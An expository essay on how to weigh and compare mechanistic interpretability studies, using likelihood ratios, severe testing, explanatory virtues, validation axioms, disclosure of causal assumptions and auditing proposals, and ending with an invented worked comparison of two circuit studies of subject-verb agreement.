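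Control experiments leave less room for this kind of dispute. Suppose the rival explanation is that an untrained network would give the same result, and the researchers repeat study B's test on 20 networks with random weights. If none of them gives the result, its probability under this explanation is very likely below 0.14, which makes the ratio at least 4.3 and the belief at least 0.81. A control can also show that a test is weak. Reversing both signs in the permutation networks left them accurate, as the coset account predicted, but networks that can't use exact cosets also stayed accurate, so the ratio for that test is close to 1.

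The starting odds are also a matter of judgement. If study B's claim had started at a probability of 0.1, the same ratio of 6 would raise it to 0.4. Study B would still be the better study, but its claim would deserve less belief than study A's.

When a claim has several rivals, strong evidence against one of them may raise belief in the claim only a little. Suppose a claim and three rivals are equally likely, at 0.25 each. The result has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and under two of the rivals, but only 0.05 under the third. The result is 18 times as probable under the claim as under the third rival, but belief in the claim rises only from 0.25 to 0.33 because the result doesn't distinguish the claim from the other two rivals. The calculation also leaves out any rival that nobody has thought of.

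Researchers can multiply the ratios from two studies only if the results are independent of each other whichever explanation is true. In that case, two ratios of 6 give 36. But if both studies used the same prompts and the same ablation, a rival explanation that passed one study would probably have passed the other, so the second study would add little evidence.

Severe testing, an idea from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, leads to a similar judgement without using starting odds. For Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false. Study B's test was more severe, because its claim would have had a 90% chance of failing if the rival were true, compared with 20% for study A's claim.

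Mayo puts more emphasis on how researchers arrived at the result. Suppose they tested 20 heads, each with a 10% chance of passing by luck, and reported only a head that passed. The chance of at least one lucky pass is 88%, so the test was not severe. Someone who calculated a likelihood ratio from the published head alone would miss this, although a careful analyst would use the probability that any of the 20 would pass. Either way, the reader needs to know about the other 19 heads, which is a good reason to give more weight to a study that fixed its analysis in advance.

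### Narrow claims and broad claims

If a broad claim implies a narrow one, the broad claim can't be more probable than the narrow one, whatever its faithfulness score. Suppose it is 90% likely that a group of heads influences a behaviour on certain templates. A broader claim might add that the heads play the same role with any wording, which is 70% likely given the narrow claim, and that no other algorithm fits, which is 50% likely given both. The broader claim is then about 32% likely (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). A faithfulness score of 98% on the original templates would be almost no evidence for either addition.

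The broad claim would be more useful if true, and a field that published only narrow claims would never explain a whole behaviour, so the narrow study isn't necessarily more valuable. But the two studies should be compared on claims of the same breadth. If the broad study also has weaker evidence for the narrow claim, the narrow study is better on the question they share.

Two studies can also be stronger on different questions, which an overall ranking would hide. Mahale's flip rate is better evidence of how often different settings lead to different circuits, while the transfer tests by Makou and colleagues are better evidence of whether those differences matter for how the network works.

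How exact an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for steering, it may be enough to find a set of directions that contains a concept along with related concepts. Editing a single fact requires a way to change that fact alone. A study that finds the right set of directions but can't separate them may therefore be conclusive enough for steering but not for editing.

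### When accuracy, simplicity and scope pull apart

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws on philosophy of science for a longer list of qualities to compare. It first requires an explanation to be about real parts of the network, to trace causes step by step and to make testable predictions. Among explanations that qualify, it recommends preferring those with more "explanatory virtues", meaning qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. These are the main ones:

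| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable |
| Precision | Its predictions are narrow, so many results would contradict it |
| Co-explanation | It predicts several results together better than it predicts them separately |
| Fruitfulness | It makes data that researchers collect later probable |
| Simplicity | It needs few parts or a short description |
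| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

Accuracy here means the probability of the data given the explanation, so the ratio of two explanations' accuracies on the same data is a likelihood ratio.

Co-explanation measures how much more probable an explanation makes a set of results together than they would be if they were unrelated. Suppose the explanation is that one head serves two tasks. Under this explanation, ablating the head has a 50% chance of harming each task and a 45% chance of harming both. If the two results were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%. The explanation makes the joint result 1.8 times as probable as that, so its co-explanation is the logarithm of 1.8.

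An explanation is hard to vary if any small change would lower this score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is −10 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and takes 20 bits to write down. Its score is −30. Adding an exception for some awkward prompts raises the probability to 1 in 256, or −8, but takes another 5 bits to write down. The new score is −33, so the exception isn't worth adding.

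Parts of real explanations can be easy to vary. Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Mover Heads help the model hedge. Someone could replace "hedge" with "correct earlier mistakes" and the reported measurements would fit no worse.

These virtues often conflict. A complete record of every calculation in a network is perfectly accurate but simplifies nothing. Sorting the inputs into a few groups and giving a typical output for each is simple, but it is usually inaccurate and doesn't identify causes. Wang and colleagues' naïve circuit was simpler and more faithful than their full one, but less complete.

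Widening the scope can also make an explanation worse. To cover more kinds of sentence, researchers may have to add exceptions or accept more errors. *Evaluating Explanations* illustrates the danger of valuing scope too highly with conspiracy theories, which connect a remarkable number of facts but only by adding complicated excuses for whatever doesn't fit.

Even simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation with 10 features from a list of 1,000, and another uses 8 features from a list of a million. The second description has fewer parts, but the first is shorter, because identifying a feature takes about 10 bits in the short list and about 20 in the long one, for totals of about 100 and 160 bits. *Evaluating Explanations* prefers measures of description length to counting parts,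 but says the right measure for interpretability is still an open question.

If one explanation is simpler than another, equally broad and at least as accurate, it is reasonable to prefer it. When these virtues conflict, there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other. *Evaluating Explanations* considers simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. Of these, simplicity seems the least reliable sign of truth in a trained network, because the mechanism may be complicated. The simplest account of how GPT-2 small copies names would leave out its eight backup heads. Fruitfulness is more reliable, because new data can show that an explanation is wrong.

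It also rates whole methods by these virtues. Circuit analysis does well on making testable claims but poorly on connecting its findings, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom ask which parts it shares with other circuits. Such ratings may help a researcher choose a method, but they don't show which of two studies is right.

### Checking every step of an explanation

An explanation can predict a model's final output well but get the intermediate steps wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms, or basic requirements, that cover both the output and the steps.

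They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One translation turns the network's activations into the terms of the explanation, much as a probe does. Another turns those terms back into activations. Each of the four axioms below must hold for at least a stated share of inputs, at every step:

| Axiom | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | They run the explanation from the beginning up to this step. Does its value match the one they read from the network? |
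| 2. Component equivalence | They read the value before this step from the network and apply only this step of the explanation. Does the result match the network's next value? |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | They replace everything in the network up to this step with the explanation. Does the final output stay the same? |
| 4. Component replaceability | They replace only this step of the network. Does the final output stay the same? |

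Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on a logic problem. Given a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)", the network is trained to determine whether the whole formula can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. According to their explanation, the network first identifies the separate clauses and then tests different combinations of true and false, of which there are 32 for five letters. They report evidence that this explanation satisfies the four axioms.

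To check an axiom, researchers count how often it fails on test inputs. If it fails on 20 of 1,000 inputs, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 20%. With 50 steps, that figure reaches 100%, so the separate checks would guarantee nothing about the whole explanation. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of modular addition reported evidence similar to what axioms 2 and 4 call for, but nothing similar for axioms 1 and 3. They also criticise interchange intervention accuracy for comparing only the outputs.

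They consider the axioms necessary for a valid explanation, but perhaps not sufficient. One remaining problem is that the four axioms don't by themselves limit how complicated a translation can be. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. An untrained network would therefore be a useful control here too.

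The axioms are most useful for comparing two studies when both report results for them on the same test inputs. Suppose explanation A gives the right output on 99% of inputs but the right intermediate values on only 60%, while explanation B scores 94% on both. A is better for predicting what the network will do, but B is better supported as an account of how the network does it.

### What should a study disclose?

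A reader can compare two studies this way only if the researchers state what their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose five requirements for papers in the field:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
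3. Number the assumptions under which the evidence would single out the proposed mechanism, and give reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusion if the key assumptions were false.

Activation patching, for example, relies on the assumptions that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the metric captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu borrow the practice of stating such assumptions from economics, where researchers expect a causal claim to come with them. Stating them shows critics exactly what to challenge, though it has not ended disputes in economics.

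Their evidence that the field needs such a rule comes from two audits. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on these assumptions or fully tested one, and only three partly tested one. This seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, whose paper was counted as having no such test, because their completeness test could have failed, partly did, and showed how much their circuit was missing.

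Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. The coders again found no section on assumptions in any of them, and Lin and Liu treat this as their firmest result. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract wouldn't contain such a section, so they would have found none even if the full papers had them. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 for what the full papers disclose, and the larger audit adds almost nothing to the smaller one on that question.

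The other main result is how many papers treat a test score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu counted 19 of 30 when they resolved disagreements in the papers' favour and 26 when they resolved them the other way. The coders agreed on 77% of papers for this question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. They agreed on only 57% about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a kappa of 0.26. Another coder's labels for the same question had a kappa of just 0.08 against the settled labels.

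Lin and Liu suggest that the low agreement supports their proposal, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. That is plausible, but vague coding rules could produce the same disagreement. The proposal doesn't depend on the audits, because a reader needs to know the assumptions to judge whether evidence singles out a mechanism, no matter how many papers already state them.

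### Auditing and the case against checklists

Disclosure would help with new papers, but much of what researchers know about older ones is scattered. For example, Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who tested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but that result is in a forum comment, not in the published paper on the circuit.

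They propose a public platform where researchers could post such results and revise their assessments at any time, alongside ordinary peer review. It would have three main parts:

- **Continuous reviewing.** Users could comment on a single graph or experiment and add replications, negative results and unfinished work.
- **Shared guidelines.** When the same problem kept appearing, users could propose a rule for avoiding it, debate the evidence and revise the rule later.
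- **Tracking of claims.** Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be false, the platform would flag every claim that depended on it.

Lan and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could trace these links and estimate how well supported each claim is, with people making the final judgement.

One of their examples is an audit of a model that decides whether a patient's description suggests a heart attack. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors first define the behaviour exactly and fix the versions of the model, code and data. They then read the altered descriptions used for patching to check that they change the medical meaning but still look like normal text. Finally, they repeat the localisation and measure the model on the original, altered and patched descriptions. This would catch many errors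 that someone reading only the paper could not see.

The platform is only a proposal. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered the active users it would need, and they acknowledge that expert opinions could be biased and votes could be manipulated. Even if a study had a high vote or an automatic score, readers would still need to check which rival explanations its experiments ruled out.

The guidelines could also turn into a checklist. Lan and colleagues warn that passing it might make a study look rigorous when it isn't. Lin and Liu see a similar risk that authors would add standard paragraphs about assumptions without thinking about them.

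A checklist can record whether researchers ran a test, but it can't easily record whether a false claim would have failed that test. The coset study, for example, would have earned a tick for its interventions. Adding up ticks makes this worse, because a study that meets nine minor requirements but lacks one essential control would outscore a study that has the control but meets none of the nine. Fixed rules can also discourage new methods, or become outdated when researchers discover a new way for a test to mislead.

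Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal, open to revision and only one part of an assessment. They point to standards in other fields, including a list of the minimum information that biologists should report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. That list is probably the best model for interpretability. A checklist is a good way to make sure that a paper reports its ablation method, failed attempts and controls, but a poor way to decide whether the paper is right.

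### A worked comparison

Suppose two studies examine how the same language model chooses between "is" and "are". Both summaries are invented.

In Study A, the researchers used 5,000 sentences such as "The keys near the cabinet are". When they ablated all attention heads outside a circuit of 40, the model retained 96% of its original logit difference. They conclude that the circuit finds the sentence's subject and passes its number (singular or plural) to the verb. In their account, head 14.3 carries this number.

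**Study B** examined only head 14.3, using 400 sentences such as "Near the cabinets the key is". The researchers replaced the head's output with its output on a version of the sentence in which one noun had changed number. Changing the first noun moved the logit difference by 0.80 on average. Changing the subject moved it by 0.05, about as much as the same swap in a randomly chosen head. A second group measured 0.72 and 0.06 on new sentences. The researchers conclude that head 14.3 carries the number of the first noun. They also report that the full model chose the right verb in 92% of the sentences.

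Restated in common terms, study A makes three claims: that 40 heads suffice on the sentences it tested, that those heads find the subject, and that head 14.3 carries the subject's number. Study B makes one claim, about what head 14.3 carries, so the two studies directly conflict only over that head.

The studies rule out different rival explanations. In study A's sentences, the noun nearest the verb isn't the subject, so the circuit can't simply be following the nearest noun. But the first noun is always the subject, so a circuit that followed the first noun would have produced the same 96%. Study A's likelihood ratio for following the subject versus following the first noun is therefore 1, despite its higher score and larger sample.

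Study B separated the first noun from the subject. A reader might give its result a probability of 0.7 if the head carries the first noun's number and 0.05 if it carries the subject's. That ratio of 14 would raise the reader's belief in study B's claim from 0.5 to 0.93. A more sceptical reader who replaced 0.05 with 0.2 would still reach 0.78. The second group's result makes a fluke less likely, but it shouldn't get full weight as an independent test because both groups used the same kind of swap.

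Study B hasn't ruled out every other explanation. The head might carry the grammatical number of whichever noun follows the first "the", which in these sentences is also the first noun. A sentence like "Near old cabinets the key is" would distinguish the two explanations, because its first noun is "cabinets" but the noun after "the" is "key".

So study B has better evidence on what head 14.3 carries, and study A has the only evidence on whether the 40 heads suffice. Neither settles whether the circuit finds the subject. The full model usually gets study B's sentences right, so some part of it must do more than follow the first noun, but that part could be inside or outside the circuit. To find out, the researchers could run the 40-head circuit alone on sentences like "Near the cabinets the key". If it prefers "is" on most of them, study A is wrong about one head but may be right about the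 circuit. If it prefers "are", the circuit is following the first noun, and the full model relies on something study A left out.
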